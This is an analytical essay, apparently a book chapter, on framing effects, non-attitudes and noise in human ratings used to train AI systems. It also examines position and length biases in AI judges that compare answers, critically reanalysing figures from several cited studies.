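A hospital might record whether each lung cancer patient chooses surgery or radiation, and developers might later treat these records as the patients' preferences when they train software to recommend treatments. If wording matters as much as it did in McNeil's experiment, 75 out of 100 patients would choose surgery when told their chances of survival, and 58 would when told their chances of death. At least 17 of the 100 records would therefore show a different preference if the doctor had used the other wording.

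The number of patients whose choice depends on the wording could be higher than 17, because some may switch in the opposite direction. At the extreme, 42 would switch from surgery to radiation when they heard about deaths, and 25 would switch from radiation to surgery, which also leaves a difference of 17. So the data are compatible with any number from 17 to 67. We can't identify these patients from a single record, because a patient who would choose surgery under either wording looks the same as one who chose it because she heard "90 survive".

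The effect would be hard to notice in the records. The wording would account for only about 3% of the variation in patients' choices if half of them heard each version, and for none of it if they all heard survival figures.

Repeating a question with the same wording doesn't reveal a framing effect. A patient might choose surgery every time she reads the survival figures and radiation every time she reads the mortality figures. Her answers to either version would be consistent, so a hospital that used only one version would see no occasion noise.

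Giving people both sets of figures together doesn't guarantee a neutral answer. Mazur and Hickam (1990), in *Treatment Preferences of Patients and Physicians*, showed people survival and mortality together, using the lung cancer data without naming the disease or the treatments. Patients chose as one would expect if they had seen only the mortality figures. In Geneva, too, the people who read all three descriptions answered much like those who had read only about deaths. The Geneva researchers used the answers to the combined description as their standard and concluded that the mortality figures caused the least bias. That conclusion holds only if the combined description is neutral, and people may simply give more weight to bad news when they read both.

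Mazur and Hickam then gave the results at six points in time instead of three, again with both wordings, and both patients and doctors leaned towards surgery. The amount of detail shifted the choice even though the researchers had controlled for gain and loss wording. Clearer numbers are still worth having because they can prevent misunderstandings, such as a patient believing that 108 out of 100 people die. But there may be no single correct presentation whose answers could serve as ground truth for all the others.

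A hospital could at least record the exact wording along with the choice, and anyone collecting ratings of AI answers could likewise record the instructions given to raters. The hospital could also describe the options to the patient in terms of survival at one visit and mortality at another. If she chooses surgery both times, that is much better evidence of what she wants than a single answer. If she chooses surgery once and radiation once, she may have no settled preference, and some psychologists think that people often form such preferences only when asked. The record should then keep both answers, because neither shows which treatment she would stand by.

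## What a rating measures when there is no right answer

A patient whose choice changes with the wording of the options may not have made a mistake either time. Prison sentences and ratings of poems or AI answers may also differ without anyone being mistaken, and some critics of the book *Noise* think this undermines much of its argument.

### Error without a target

*Signal failure* (2021), a review in Prospect, accepts that moving everyone's judgments to their average reduces the total squared error, even if that average is wrong. But the book it reviews exempts evaluative judgments from its error equation, and sentencing, one of the book's main examples, seems to depend on such judgments. The review asks what signal the noise is obscuring if no sentence is the true one. Older words such as "subjective" and "inconsistent" might describe the variation better.

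The spread of judgments can be measured without a right answer, but it would be the same whether one of the judges is right, all of them are defensible, or none is. *Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, a review in the *Michigan Law Review*, objects that the book defines noise as unwanted variation without asking who decides what is unwanted, and asks why the lenient judges are the noisy ones. Under the formula for level noise, a harsh judge adds just as much as a lenient one. But a court system that wants to reduce the spread has to decide which sentences judges should converge on, and there is no particular reason to think the average of past sentences is fair.

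Another reply is that unequal treatment is unfair in itself. If two people did the same thing but one gets two years and the other six because they drew different judges, they have a complaint even if there is no correct sentence. The Prospect reviewer agrees, and for courts this is probably enough to justify reducing the spread. But it gives little guidance on how long sentences should be, since giving both people twenty years would also be equal treatment. The argument is also weaker for ratings, because nobody is wronged when two annotators disagree about a poem. Any harm comes later, through the model that developers train on the ratings, and depends on what the developers were trying to measure.

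The reviewer also doubted that convergence always helps when a true value does exist, because errors in one direction can do far more harm than errors in the other. The book gives the example of an elevator, where overestimating the maximum load would be catastrophic. Suppose the true limit is 1,000 kg and two engineers estimate 900 and 1,140 (invented figures). Each kilogram too low does 1 unit of harm and each kilogram too high does 10. Their errors do 100 and 1,400 units of harm, or 750 on average. If both adopt their average estimate of 1,020, each error does only 200. The book's argument therefore holds even when the harms are unequal, as long as each further kilogram of error does at least as much harm as the one before. It fails when the harm jumps at a threshold. If any estimate above 1,000 causes an accident and further error makes it no worse, the separate estimates cause one accident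 and the shared estimate causes two.

Noise may also be useful. In *An exchange of letters on the role of noise in collective intelligence* (2022), Kahneman and his two coauthors on the book discuss with the complexity researchers David Krakauer and David Wolpert whether noise holds a group back or helps it find intelligent solutions. *Noise in Cognition* proposes that individual brains use randomness to explore alternative hypotheses, which would make noise part of how people think well.

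This is compatible with wanting less noise in verdicts. Random variation helps a search if somebody later compares the results and discards the bad ones. A prison sentence or a training label usually comes at the end of the process, when nobody will compare it with alternatives. Variety might help people writing sample answers for an AI system, but it is hard to see what they would gain if their grades for the same answer drifted during the afternoon.

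### Four reasons for different ratings

A person can rate the same AI answer differently because of a slip. In *Position*, a paper on whether ratings of AI systems reflect real preferences, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) describe a system that repeated a user's question word for word instead of answering it. One annotator gave this response 47 out of 100 on one occasion and 1 on another, most likely because they didn't read it properly when they gave it 47.

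Raters can also differ in their values, as sentencing judges do when they disagree about the aims of punishment. A believer and an atheist can read an AI's answer about whether God exists with equal care and disagree about how good it is. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024) found a cluster of conversations in which seven religious and seven irreligious people had asked this question. Across such clusters, people who had asked the same thing still rated answers differently.

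Annotators may also give different ratings because they understand the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and another practical. These annotators could give very different scores to a warm but vague reply to someone who has lost a job, even if they all wanted the same things from an AI.

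Finally, an annotator may have no settled opinion. The form still requires a number, so the annotator supplies one.

Asking the same person again only partly separates these cases. Slips and missing opinions tend to produce a different answer the second time, while values and interpretations of the question tend to produce the same one. An annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will look as consistent as one who understood the question as intended, so someone has to ask annotators what they thought the word meant to tell the two apart.

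### Opinions that appear when someone asks

The idea that people answer questions without having an opinion comes from political surveys. *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (Converse, 1964) used a study that asked the same Americans the same policy questions about two years apart. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side both times, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had tossed a coin.

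Converse was testing whether ordinary voters' opinions seemed unconnected because each voter had a private logic that didn't show up in surveys. If so, voters should at least give the same answers when asked again. Their party loyalties were stable, far more so than their opinions on any policy. The least stable answers were about the roles of government and private business in areas such as housing and utilities. Converse thought the typical citizen had probably never considered this question outside an interview and never would. Researchers now call such answers non-attitudes.

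The figure of 13 in 20 fits two quite different pictures of the public. In one, 30% of people have a fixed opinion and 70% answer at random, so that half of that 70% happen to repeat themselves:

0.30 + 0.70 / 2 = 0.65

In the other, everybody has a weak leaning and gives the favoured answer 77% of the time:

0.77² + 0.23² ≈ 0.65

If the first account is right, most of the answers are worthless to anyone who uses them, but if the second is right, every answer carries a little information. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that an annotator who prefers one answer in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and that it can be reasonable to train a model on that preference.

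Converse estimated from voting records that 18 in 20 members of Congress would keep their positions over two years, so it was possible to have a view on the questions. But politicians vote in public and under pressure from their parties, which makes them an unusually steady comparison group. Unclear questions may also have caused some of the instability in the public's answers. Converse noted that the one about government and business didn't make clear which side would gain from which arrangement. Ghafouri and colleagues also acknowledge that rating a concrete AI answer is often easier than taking a position on public utilities.

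### Preferences built during the task

A person can also have real reasons for an answer without having had a preference before the question. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) begins with an old story about three baseball umpires, the last of whom says of the pitches, "They ain't nothing till I call them." Slovic thinks people often form their preferences in the same way, only when asked to choose, at least when the choice is complex, important and unfamiliar.

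The main evidence is that people rank the same options differently when they answer in a different form. Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic offered gamblers in a Las Vegas casino pairs of bets like this one:

| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer | 11/12 chance to win 12 chips | 1/12 chance to lose 24 chips | +9 chips |
| Riskier | 2/12 chance to win 79 chips | 10/12 chance to lose 5 chips | +9 chips |

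People split about evenly when choosing between a safer and a riskier bet. But when they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 88% put a higher price on the riskier one. Even among those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% priced the riskier one higher, so their prices ranked the bets in the opposite order from their choices.

A price is an amount of money, so people who set one seem to start from the 79-chip prize and adjust downwards too little. When choosing, people focus more on the chance of winning. If this explanation is right, reversals should be less common when the prizes aren't money. In a later experiment, they fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things like film passes and restaurant dinners.

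The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding. They listed thirteen possible flaws in the research, such as weak incentives, and designed experiments around them, but the reversals remained. Other researchers later eliminated the reversals in markets with repeated trading, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. So people can learn to make their choices and prices agree, but raters seldom work under those conditions.

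The effect also appears outside gambling. In a question about road safety, 67% of people chose a programme that saved more lives over one that saved each life more cheaply. Other people saw the same programmes with one number missing and filled in the value that would make the two equally attractive. Judging by their answers, only 4% would choose the programme that saved more lives. Slovic's explanation is that people give extra weight to whatever matters most when they choose, partly because it gives them a good reason for the choice.

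This complicates the case for pairwise comparison, which removes most level noise but may also change which of two AI answers wins. An annotator might choose the more accurate answer when the two are side by side, but give the more charming one a higher score when rating each separately. Neither format obviously reveals the true preference. Slovic quotes a suggestion that designers of such surveys should see themselves less as archaeologists uncovering values than as architects helping to build them.

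### A greeting rated 10, 50 and 100

Ghafouri and colleagues (ICML 2026) looked for non-attitudes and constructed preferences in two public collections of ratings. For PRISM, Kirk and colleagues asked 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk to AI models and rate the replies on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 that the users couldn't see. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate how harmful the same 150 requests to an AI were, on a scale from 0 to 100.

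Ghafouri and colleagues looked for cases where one person had rated nearly the same thing twice. They used a small language model that turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They required the two lists to have a similarity of at least 0.9 (out of 1) for PRISM and 0.7 for PluriHarms, where nobody rated the same request twice. They called a pair inconsistent if the person's two scores differed by 15 points or more, about one standard deviation of such differences.

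| Collection | Similar pairs | Inconsistent pairs | Share | Average gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 683 | 136 | 19.9% | 23.7 |
| PluriHarms | 673 | 240 | 35.7% | 16.3 |

In the most striking case, a PRISM user said "Hello", the AI replied "Hi there! How can I help you today?", and the user's three ratings of this exchange were 10, 50 and 100. Another user rated the same correct explanation of geocaching rules 89 and then 15. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 inconsistent PRISM cases in which the prompt, the answer and the AI model were identical. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement errors such as careless reading, and one as a real but unsettled view.

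The percentages in the table are less informative than they look. The 673 PluriHarms pairs come from only seven pairs of requests, each rated by up to 100 people. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that only three of the seven pairs had the same meaning. In the other four, they expected people to rate one request as more harmful, for example because it asked for more graphic cruelty to an animal. Their detailed results imply that 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" ratings were gaps of more than 15 points in the expected direction, so these people had noticed a real difference between the requests.

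The three equivalent pairs are a better test. In these pairs, 29% of people scored the two requests more than 15 points apart, and 17% scored them more than 30 apart. Two requests about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls got average ratings of 79.6 and 64.7, and one person rated them 100 and 0. Wording seems to have shifted these ratings mostly in one direction, which makes the effect a bias. Two questions about finding weaknesses in software had almost the same average, 48.2 and 49.3, yet 22% of people rated them more than 30 points apart, so the individual changes cancelled out. But nobody rated an identical request twice, so we don't know how much of these differences would have appeared with identical wording.

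The PRISM figures are hard to reconcile with each other. If four-fifths of the gaps were below 15 points, the rest would have to average almost 60 points to bring the overall average to 23.7, but the 44 identical cases averaged only 35. For the same similarity threshold, an appendix gives a very different count of 24,138 inconsistent pairs out of 43,933 (54.9%). That larger set probably includes different answers to the same prompt, because PRISM users rated up to four answers at once. If so, the 54.9% is a poor measure of noise, since people are supposed to score different answers differently. The same doubt applies to the paper's claim that the typical PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of pairs. Even among the 136 inconsistent pairs in the table, only 65 involved identical answers.

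Ghafouri and colleagues describe the repeated ratings as coming from different occasions, but under PRISM's design some could have come from a single comparison. After the first exchange, users compared two answers from the same model, which could be identical for a simple prompt. Someone who sees two identical answers, each with its own slider, may rate them differently because the task seems to require it. Such ratings would still be a poor measure of preference, but they wouldn't show that the person's opinion had changed over time.

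The classification of the 44 cases depends heavily on judgment too. All 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar remarks were classified as non-attitudes, which the paper presents as support for its categories. But one of the main criteria for a non-attitude was that the content gave no plausible basis for a preference, so this criterion largely guaranteed the result. A user might also have read the question differently each time, rating the greeting 100 because it was a good greeting and 10 because it contained nothing useful.

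Inattention is the simplest rival explanation for the inconsistencies. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistencies varied with wording and content, and remained among people who passed attention checks. The 15-point shift between the reactor requests is good evidence against inattention, because random carelessness should not favour one wording. Their reply is weaker for the software questions, where the changes went both ways. People can also pass an attention check and still lose concentration somewhere among 150 requests. A follow-up survey adds little, because it had only 15 participants and its 13% rate of inconsistency represents two people.

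### Consistent annotators and strict annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues also asked whether inconsistency affects the final verdicts. They sorted the PluriHarms requests into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and gave each annotator an inconsistency ratio for each theme:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's ratings within a theme / variance expected in a random set of that person's ratings

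A ratio near 0 means the person rated everything in the theme about the same, and a ratio near 1 means the ratings varied as much as in a random selection. The less consistent half of the annotators rated harm 13.2 points lower on average than the more consistent half. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency makes verdicts more lenient.

But a person should rate requests within a theme differently if some are more harmful than others. To include such differences in their collection, Li and colleagues had an AI model write eleven versions of each starting request, from completely harmless to clearly harmful, and selected 150 that varied widely in harm. Somebody who gives every request about self-harm a 90 will get a better consistency score than somebody who distinguishes a request for help from a request for instructions.

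Strictness can lower the ratio by itself. Suppose 120 of the 150 requests belong to harm themes, and that 30 of these are very harmful and 90 mildly harmful. The remaining 30 are harmless and belong to no theme. A strict annotator gives 90 to anything harmful and 0 to the rest. A lenient one gives 90 only to the very harmful requests and 0 to the rest. Both follow a fixed rule perfectly. If the very harmful requests are spread evenly across the themes, the results are:

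| Annotator | Variance within themes | Variance over all requests | Inconsistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0 | 1,296 | 0 |
| Lenient | 1,519 | 1,296 | 1.2 |

The numbers are invented, and the real data are surely messier, but the example shows that the formula could create part of the link between inconsistency and leniency.

Removing annotators also has a smaller effect than the paper's summary suggests. The summary reports that filtering out inconsistent annotators shifts the average rating by over 13 points, but this is the gap between the more consistent half and the less consistent half. Removing one half moves the overall average by 6.6 points. The summary also reports that filtering reverses the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. According to the appendix, the verdict changed for 17 of the 150 requests (11.3%) when only the more consistent half voted, and for 11 when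 only the less consistent half voted. The 18.6% figure matches only the sum of these two counts.

Some verdicts would reverse no matter which annotators were removed. The simulation drew five annotators at a time and called a request harmful if most of them rated it above 50. If 60% of all annotators rate a request above 50, a random group of five will reach the opposite verdict 32% of the time. Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline requests, so close votes were common. Repeating the draw many times reduces this problem, but a fair test would also compare randomly chosen halves of the annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues don't report that comparison.

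There is no good reason yet to think that the more consistent annotators were more correct. They were more severe, and nobody had an independent measure of harm to check their ratings against. The four pairs of requests with an expected order could have provided a partial check, by showing whether annotators with low ratios put the requests in that order more often. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open the separate question of whether removing or reweighting annotators makes a better reward model.

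Their more general point survives these problems, because some people do give very different scores to identical or nearly identical material.

### Applying a rule or giving an opinion

What counts as an error depends on what the annotators were asked to do. A developer can give them a fixed rule to apply whether or not they agree with it, such as "mark a request as harmful if it asks how to disable a safety system". Or the developer can ask for their own view. PRISM asked for annotators' own views and gave no guidelines about what makes an answer good. PluriHarms gave an example for each end of its scale, a question about the weather and one about child trafficking, and told people to place everything else according to their own values and judgment.

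| What happens | Under a fixed rule | Under personal opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Two people disagree | One has made a mistake, or the rule is unclear | They may simply have different views |
| One person gives two answers | A mistake, or an unclear rule | A mistake, a change of mind or no settled view |
| Everyone agrees | The rule is clear, but may be a bad one | The group shares a view, which other people may not |

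Kahneman's idea of noise fits best when annotators apply a fixed rule, because he used the term especially for people "who are supposed to be interchangeable" (quoted in Conversable Economist). Annotators who report their own opinions are not interchangeable, since there would otherwise be no reason to ask more than one of them.

A rule also lets people check a disputed verdict against its text. Under the rule about safety systems, both reactor requests are harmful, and the annotator who rated one of them 0 made a mistake. But the rule's author has then made the value judgment for everyone. If the rule is too strict, annotators will agree on verdicts that are too strict, as with sentencing guidelines. Written criteria also leave things out, as the large comparison of creative texts found.

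Averaging opinions can hide real disagreement. Kirk and colleagues estimated how often Americans would choose each of 21 AI models if they saw it with three others picked at random. Even the most popular model would be chosen only 45% of the time. A developer who adopts it as "what people prefer" would give most users something other than their first choice.

Opinion-based ratings still contain noise, and the dispute over PluriHarms is largely about how much. Li and colleagues treat disagreement as a sign of people's different perspectives. They found that people with more experience of online abuse tended to rate requests as more harmful, and more educated people tended to rate them as less harmful. But such traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the analysis included combinations of traits, while features of the requests explained 27.3%. Much of the remaining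 variation could reflect values that the questionnaires missed, or the kind of instability that worries Ghafouri and colleagues. It isn't possible to tell which from the 15,000 ratings, because each person rated each request only once.

Many instructions fall between a rule and a request for an opinion. "Choose the more helpful answer" could mean the answer the annotator would like or the one they think most users would like. An annotator who prefers a short answer but expects most users to want the longer one could reasonably choose either.

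## Order and length effects when two AI answers are compared

When annotators compare two AI answers, one has to come first, and one is usually longer. Order doesn't change an answer's quality, so researchers can test for order effects by swapping the answers and checking whether the verdict changes. The effect of length is harder to isolate, because annotators may prefer a longer answer for its content.

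### How a person and an AI judge compare answers

Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, describe how 15 annotators compared AI answers in seven languages. For each pair, an annotator read the question and two answers labelled A and B, and looked up facts where necessary. They then chose A, B or a tie on each of five criteria (relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality) and wrote a reason for each choice. Each pair took 12 minutes on average.

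An AI judge is a language model that compares two answers. A program pastes the question and both answers into one prompt, under headings such as "Assistant A" and "Assistant B", and asks for a verdict, often a single letter. A second program then searches the model's output for the verdict. In PRIMEAPE, this search failed for about one verdict in ten overall, and for between a quarter and just over a third with the three weakest judges.

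Researchers can easily show an AI judge the same two answers in both orders, because the model has no memory of the first prompt. A person would recognise the pair the second time, and the same problem makes occasion noise hard to measure.

### A term for the answer shown first

The Bradley–Terry model predicts a verdict from the gap between two scores. To allow for order, add a term β (beta) for the answer shown first. If the first answer has score f and the second has score s, then

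P(first answer wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(f − s + β))

A positive β favours the first answer and a negative β favours the second. Suppose one answer is better by 0.3 and β is 0.5:

better answer first: 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8, so it wins 69% of the time

better answer second: 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, so it wins 45% of the time

In second place, the better answer loses more often than it wins.

The two percentages together reveal both the gap and β. Convert each to log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. This turns 69% back into 0.8 and 45% back into −0.2. Then:

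gap = (0.8 + (−0.2)) / 2 = 0.3

β = (0.8 − (−0.2)) / 2 = 0.5

Showing two answers in only one order isn't enough to measure the gap between them. If the first answer wins 69% of the time, the gap could be 0.3 with a position bias β of 0.5, or 0.8 with no position bias. It could also be −0.2 with a β of 1, which would mean the worse answer is winning. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) gives the general proof that one order can't separate preference from position and that two orders can.

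*DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) shows that a loop of comparisons can also be used to estimate the order effect β, without showing every pair in both orders. If A is shown before B, B before C, and C before A, the three log-odds add up to 3β, because each score is added once and subtracted once. This would fail if the same model came first in every comparison, because its quality could not be separated from β.

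Another common approach is to randomize the order of each pair. Each model's answers then come first about half the time, so neither model gains on average. In the example, the better answer wins about 57% of the time, midway between 69% and 45%. But the judge still sees each pair in only one order, which can affect the verdict. If a judge always picks the first answer when two answers are close, the worse answer wins about 500 of every 1,000 close pairs. Randomizing the order turns the bias into noise, as happens when surgeons differ in how they word the same risk.

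Averaging the two orders doesn't fully recover the true gap either, as Cai and colleagues point out. The difference is tiny in the example above, but it is large when the gap is 1 and β is 2. The better answer then wins 95% of the time when it comes first and 27% when it comes second, for an average of 61%. A judge with no position bias would choose it 73% of the time. Putting the 61% into the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula gives a gap of 0.45, less than half the real one.

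Developers can also show an AI judge each pair in both orders and keep only the pairs where the same answer wins both times. If the two verdicts are independent, β cancels out among the pairs they keep. With a gap of 0.3 and a β of 0.5, the better answer wins 65% of the kept pairs, but the method discards 52% of all pairs. It is most likely to discard the closest ones.

### How much order affects people

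On average, people seem to favor neither position much when they compare two AI answers. In *MTalk-Bench* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2025), people listened to pairs of spoken AI replies and picked the better one. Over 1,602 comparisons, they chose the reply in the top position 49.1% of the time. The paper's measure of position bias, the top reply's share of choices minus the bottom reply's, was −1.8 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 5.5. For written answers in random order, *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) reports that people chose the second answer almost exactly half the time.

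Order can affect individual annotators even when the first and second answers are chosen equally often overall. If half of the annotators leaned towards the first answer and the other half leaned equally towards the second, the average would still be 50%. To detect these leanings, researchers would have to compare each annotator's choices across many pairs shown in random order.

The annotators in PRIMEAPE preferred answer A in 58% to 64% of non-tied judgments on every criterion except safety, where the pattern varied by language. This could be position bias, or the stronger models among the five that wrote the answers may have appeared as answer A more often. Only one annotator judged each pair, in one order, so the figures can't separate these explanations.

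### How much order affects AI judges

Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, tested how the order of two summaries affects AI judges' choices. Four AI models summarised 200 science articles from the *Guardian*, and four AI judges compared every pair of summaries of the same article in both orders, 1,200 pairs per judge. The judges had to name a winner. The researchers counted a reversal when the same position won in both orders, meaning the judge had chosen a different summary each time. The reversal rate ranged from 24% to 53%, depending on the judge and the layout of the prompt.

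Reversals can occur without position bias. A judge with no position bias whose choices varied randomly as the Bradley–Terry formula assumes would reverse 49% of pairs with a quality gap of 0.3, compared with 52% for a judge with a β of 0.5. The direction of the reversals is more informative. Random variation alone should lead the judge to pick the answer shown first both times in about as many pairs as the answer shown second both times. Position bias makes one of these outcomes more common, and under the formula the ratio of first-position to second-position reversals is e^(2β), whatever the quality gaps are. β is therefore half the natural logarithm of that ratio. The β columns below apply this rule to Zarei and colleagues' counts.

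| AI judge | Article first: position 1 won twice / position 2 won twice | β | Article last: position 1 won twice / position 2 won twice | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52.3% / 1.0% | +2.0 | 7.2% / 25.5% | −0.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 19.3% / 5.9% | +0.6 | 11.3% / 12.3% | 0.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 15.4% / 11.7% | +0.1 | 8.4% / 40.2% | −0.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.7% / 17.3% | −0.2 | 10.2% / 35.8% | −0.6 |

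These values are rough because they assume that β is the same for every pair and that the two verdicts are independent. Still, they suggest that GPT-OSS-120b had almost no lean towards either position when the article came last, although it reversed its verdict on 24% of the pairs. β also depends on where the article is placed. DeepSeek-V3.1 strongly favoured the first summary when the article came before the summaries, and favoured the second when the article came after them. In seven of the eight settings, the summary next to the article had the advantage.

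Zhang and colleagues' three judges are an exception to that rule. All three leaned towards the second summary, even though the source text also came before the summaries. The study's formula shifts the log-odds by twice β, so the table doubles its β estimates to match the scale used here. The third column gives the chance that the second of two equally good summaries wins, excluding ties.

| AI judge | β on this scale | Second of two equal summaries wins | Pairs where position 1 / position 2 won twice |
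|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.2 | 55% | 38 / 68 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −1.1 | 76% | 27 / 273 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −4.7 | 99% | 1 / 794 |

For GPT-4o-mini, the ratio rule gives −1.2, close to Zhang and colleagues' estimate. Claude Haiku 4.5 favored the second position so strongly that a single verdict from it provided almost no information about close pairs.

Cai and colleagues collected over 410,000 verdicts from 21 AI judges, who saw each pair of answers in both orders. The estimated order effects differed in size and direction between judges, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was again among the five most order-sensitive. To test the effect of ignoring order, they kept only 5% of the swapped verdicts from those five judges, so nearly all the data came from one order. Pooling the verdicts without an order term then predicted human choices much worse, while the method with a separate order term,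 β, for each judge stayed stable. Such an imbalance is plausible, since one of the three public collections they used had originally shown its answers in a one-sided order.

Mikhailov and colleagues allowed ties, so their figures aren't directly comparable with reversal rates from forced choices. Their position score counts +1 when the first answer wins, −1 when the second wins and 0 for a tie, averaged over both orders. They also report how often the verdict stayed the same after the swap. These are five of the twelve judges:

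| AI judge | Position score | First position won twice | Second position won twice | Verdict unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.48 | 45.7% | 3.5% | 31.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | +0.16 | 22.1% | 6.7% | 67.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.01 | 4.9% | 5.7% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5 | −0.07 | 1.0% | 6.1% | 83.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.00 | 2.2% | 3.3% | 87.4% |
| Average of all twelve | +0.14 | 15.0% | 4.2% | 64.8% |

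On average, the remaining 16% of verdicts switched between a tie and a winner. Qwen3-32B had a position score of almost zero but still changed nearly a third of its verdicts, so a balanced average does not guarantee stable verdicts. The more capable judges tended to be steadier, and newer models may be steadier still.

Position bias was strongest for relevance (+0.20) and weakest for naturalness (+0.06). It also varied by language: French, Hindi and Yoruba all had scores below +0.10, while Spanish, Norwegian and English had scores of at least +0.20. The language itself may not be the cause of this difference, because the English part of the test had extra tasks and used answers from older models, and the other languages had only 19 or 20 questions each.

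### Position as a last resort

Zarei and colleagues suspect that position decides the verdict when an AI judge can't tell which summary is better. If so, swapping the order should reverse the verdict more often when the summaries are similar. They measured similarity of meaning on a scale where 1 means identical, and the pairs with reversals averaged 0.876, barely above the 0.868 average for the others. This gives the idea little support but doesn't refute it, because two summaries can be very similar and still differ in one important fact. *FiRE* (2026) divided machine translations into easy and hard cases and concluded that sensitivity to order doesn't fully explain why AI judges agree less with people on the hard ones.

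Letting the judge answer "equal", with no other change, increased disagreements in six of eight settings, where a disagreement is any change of verdict after the two answers are swapped. The option should have helped if the judge was guessing. When the article came first, DeepSeek-V3.1 answered "equal" in only one of 1,200 pairs, but its disagreements rose from 53% to 70%, so offering the option changed its other answers.

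Zarei and colleagues got better results when they also asked the judge to write an analysis of the summaries on each criterion before choosing. The two changes together cut disagreements by 44% to 65% in all eight settings, compared with judging each criterion without either change. But that baseline was often worse than just asking which summary was better. For GPT-4o-mini with the article first, this forced choice produced 28% disagreements and the combined procedure 36%. Much of the stability came from verdicts of "equal" in both orders, which made up 51% to 67% of pairs, while the same summary won twice in only 9% to 29%. Many of the summaries may have been equally good, but the study can't confirm this because no people judged them.

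### Why a coin toss can't remove length bias

A developer can choose which of two answers appears first, but changing the order doesn't change their lengths or remove the extra facts, examples or repetitions that make one longer. Researchers can measure how often the longer answer wins, but that figure combines any length bias with any real advantage the longer answer has.

For the spoken replies in MTalk-Bench, Du and colleagues measure length bias as the share of choices for the longer reply minus the share for the shorter one:

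| Judge | Chose the longer reply | Length bias, in points |
|---|---|---|
| People | 56.5% | 12.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.0% | 4.1 |
| GPT-4o Realtime | 57.1% | 14.2 |
| Qwen-Omni-Turbo | 58.6% | 17.3 |

The three AI judges' preference for longer replies averaged 11.9 points, slightly below the 12.9 for people. Du and colleagues conclude that AI judges overvalue length, but they compare people with the highest of the three AI figures, 17.3. Two of the AI judges were above the human figure, though chance could explain the difference. The third, Gemini 2.5 Pro, clearly differed from people, but it favoured longer replies less.

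PRIMEAPE gives better evidence of a difference between people and AI judges, because both compared the same pairs. The human annotators chose the longer answer 60.2% of the time and the AI judges 64.9%. Ten of the twelve AI judges favoured it more than the annotators did. In Du and colleagues' measure, these percentages would be about 20 and 30 points.

When two answers differed in length by less than a quarter, AI judges and people chose the longer one about equally often for overall quality. When one answer was at least twice as long, AI judges chose it 9.1 percentage points more often than people did. The excess was largest for naturalness, at 6.5 points, and smallest for relevance, at 1.4. This is a little suspicious, since extra material can help an answer cover more of the question, but there is no obvious reason it would make the answer sound more human. The excess was 7.5 to 8.9 points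 in English, Norwegian, Spanish and Urdu, but slightly below zero in Hindi, where the annotators favoured long answers especially often.

### Better, or only longer?

One view is that longer answers win because they are better. They can include a missing step, a warning or a second example, and someone who asks for a travel plan will usually want more than a sentence. Du and colleagues found that very short replies did badly, which fits this view. Another view is that people mistake length for effort or knowledge. Du and colleagues also found that, beyond some minimum, extra length often added repetition or off-topic material.

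To settle this, an experimenter would have to change an answer's length but not its content, for example by padding it with restatements of its own points. None of the comparisons above do this, though an earlier step of Zarei and colleagues' experiment comes closest. In the AI models' first drafts, the longer summary won 74% of the time, although winners were only 13 or 14 words longer than losers on average. Zarei and colleagues then set a target of a tenth of the article's length for every summary. A program sent each summary back for revision, up to 100 times, until it was within 10% of the target. After that, the longer summary won 57% of the time.

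The fall from 74% to 57% is good evidence that length, or something that comes with it, mattered a lot. It doesn't show which, because a model that has to cut 14 words from a summary may well cut a fact too, and Zarei and colleagues acknowledge that revision can change the content. We would expect the same fall whether people preferred the longer summaries for their length or for the extra information in them.

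*Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) held content fixed while varying another feature of an answer, its language. It used multiple-choice questions that professionals had translated into 14 languages. AI judges chose between a right and a wrong answer, one in English and one in another language, and then chose again with the languages swapped. Most were more accurate when the right answer was in English, so they partly favored English. A similar design for length would use a full and a padded version of each answer and check whether padding helps wrong answers as much as right ones.

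### Length-controlled win rates

AlpacaEval, an automatic test of AI models, reports how often a strong AI judge prefers a model's answers to those of a reference model. It randomises the order of the answers, but its early scores favoured long ones. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced an adjustment for length, which *RainbowPO* (2024) describes. For each model, a formula similar to Bradley–Terry predicts the AI judge's choice from the question, the model and the difference in length between the two answers. Setting the length difference to zero and averaging the new predictions gives the length-controlled win rate.

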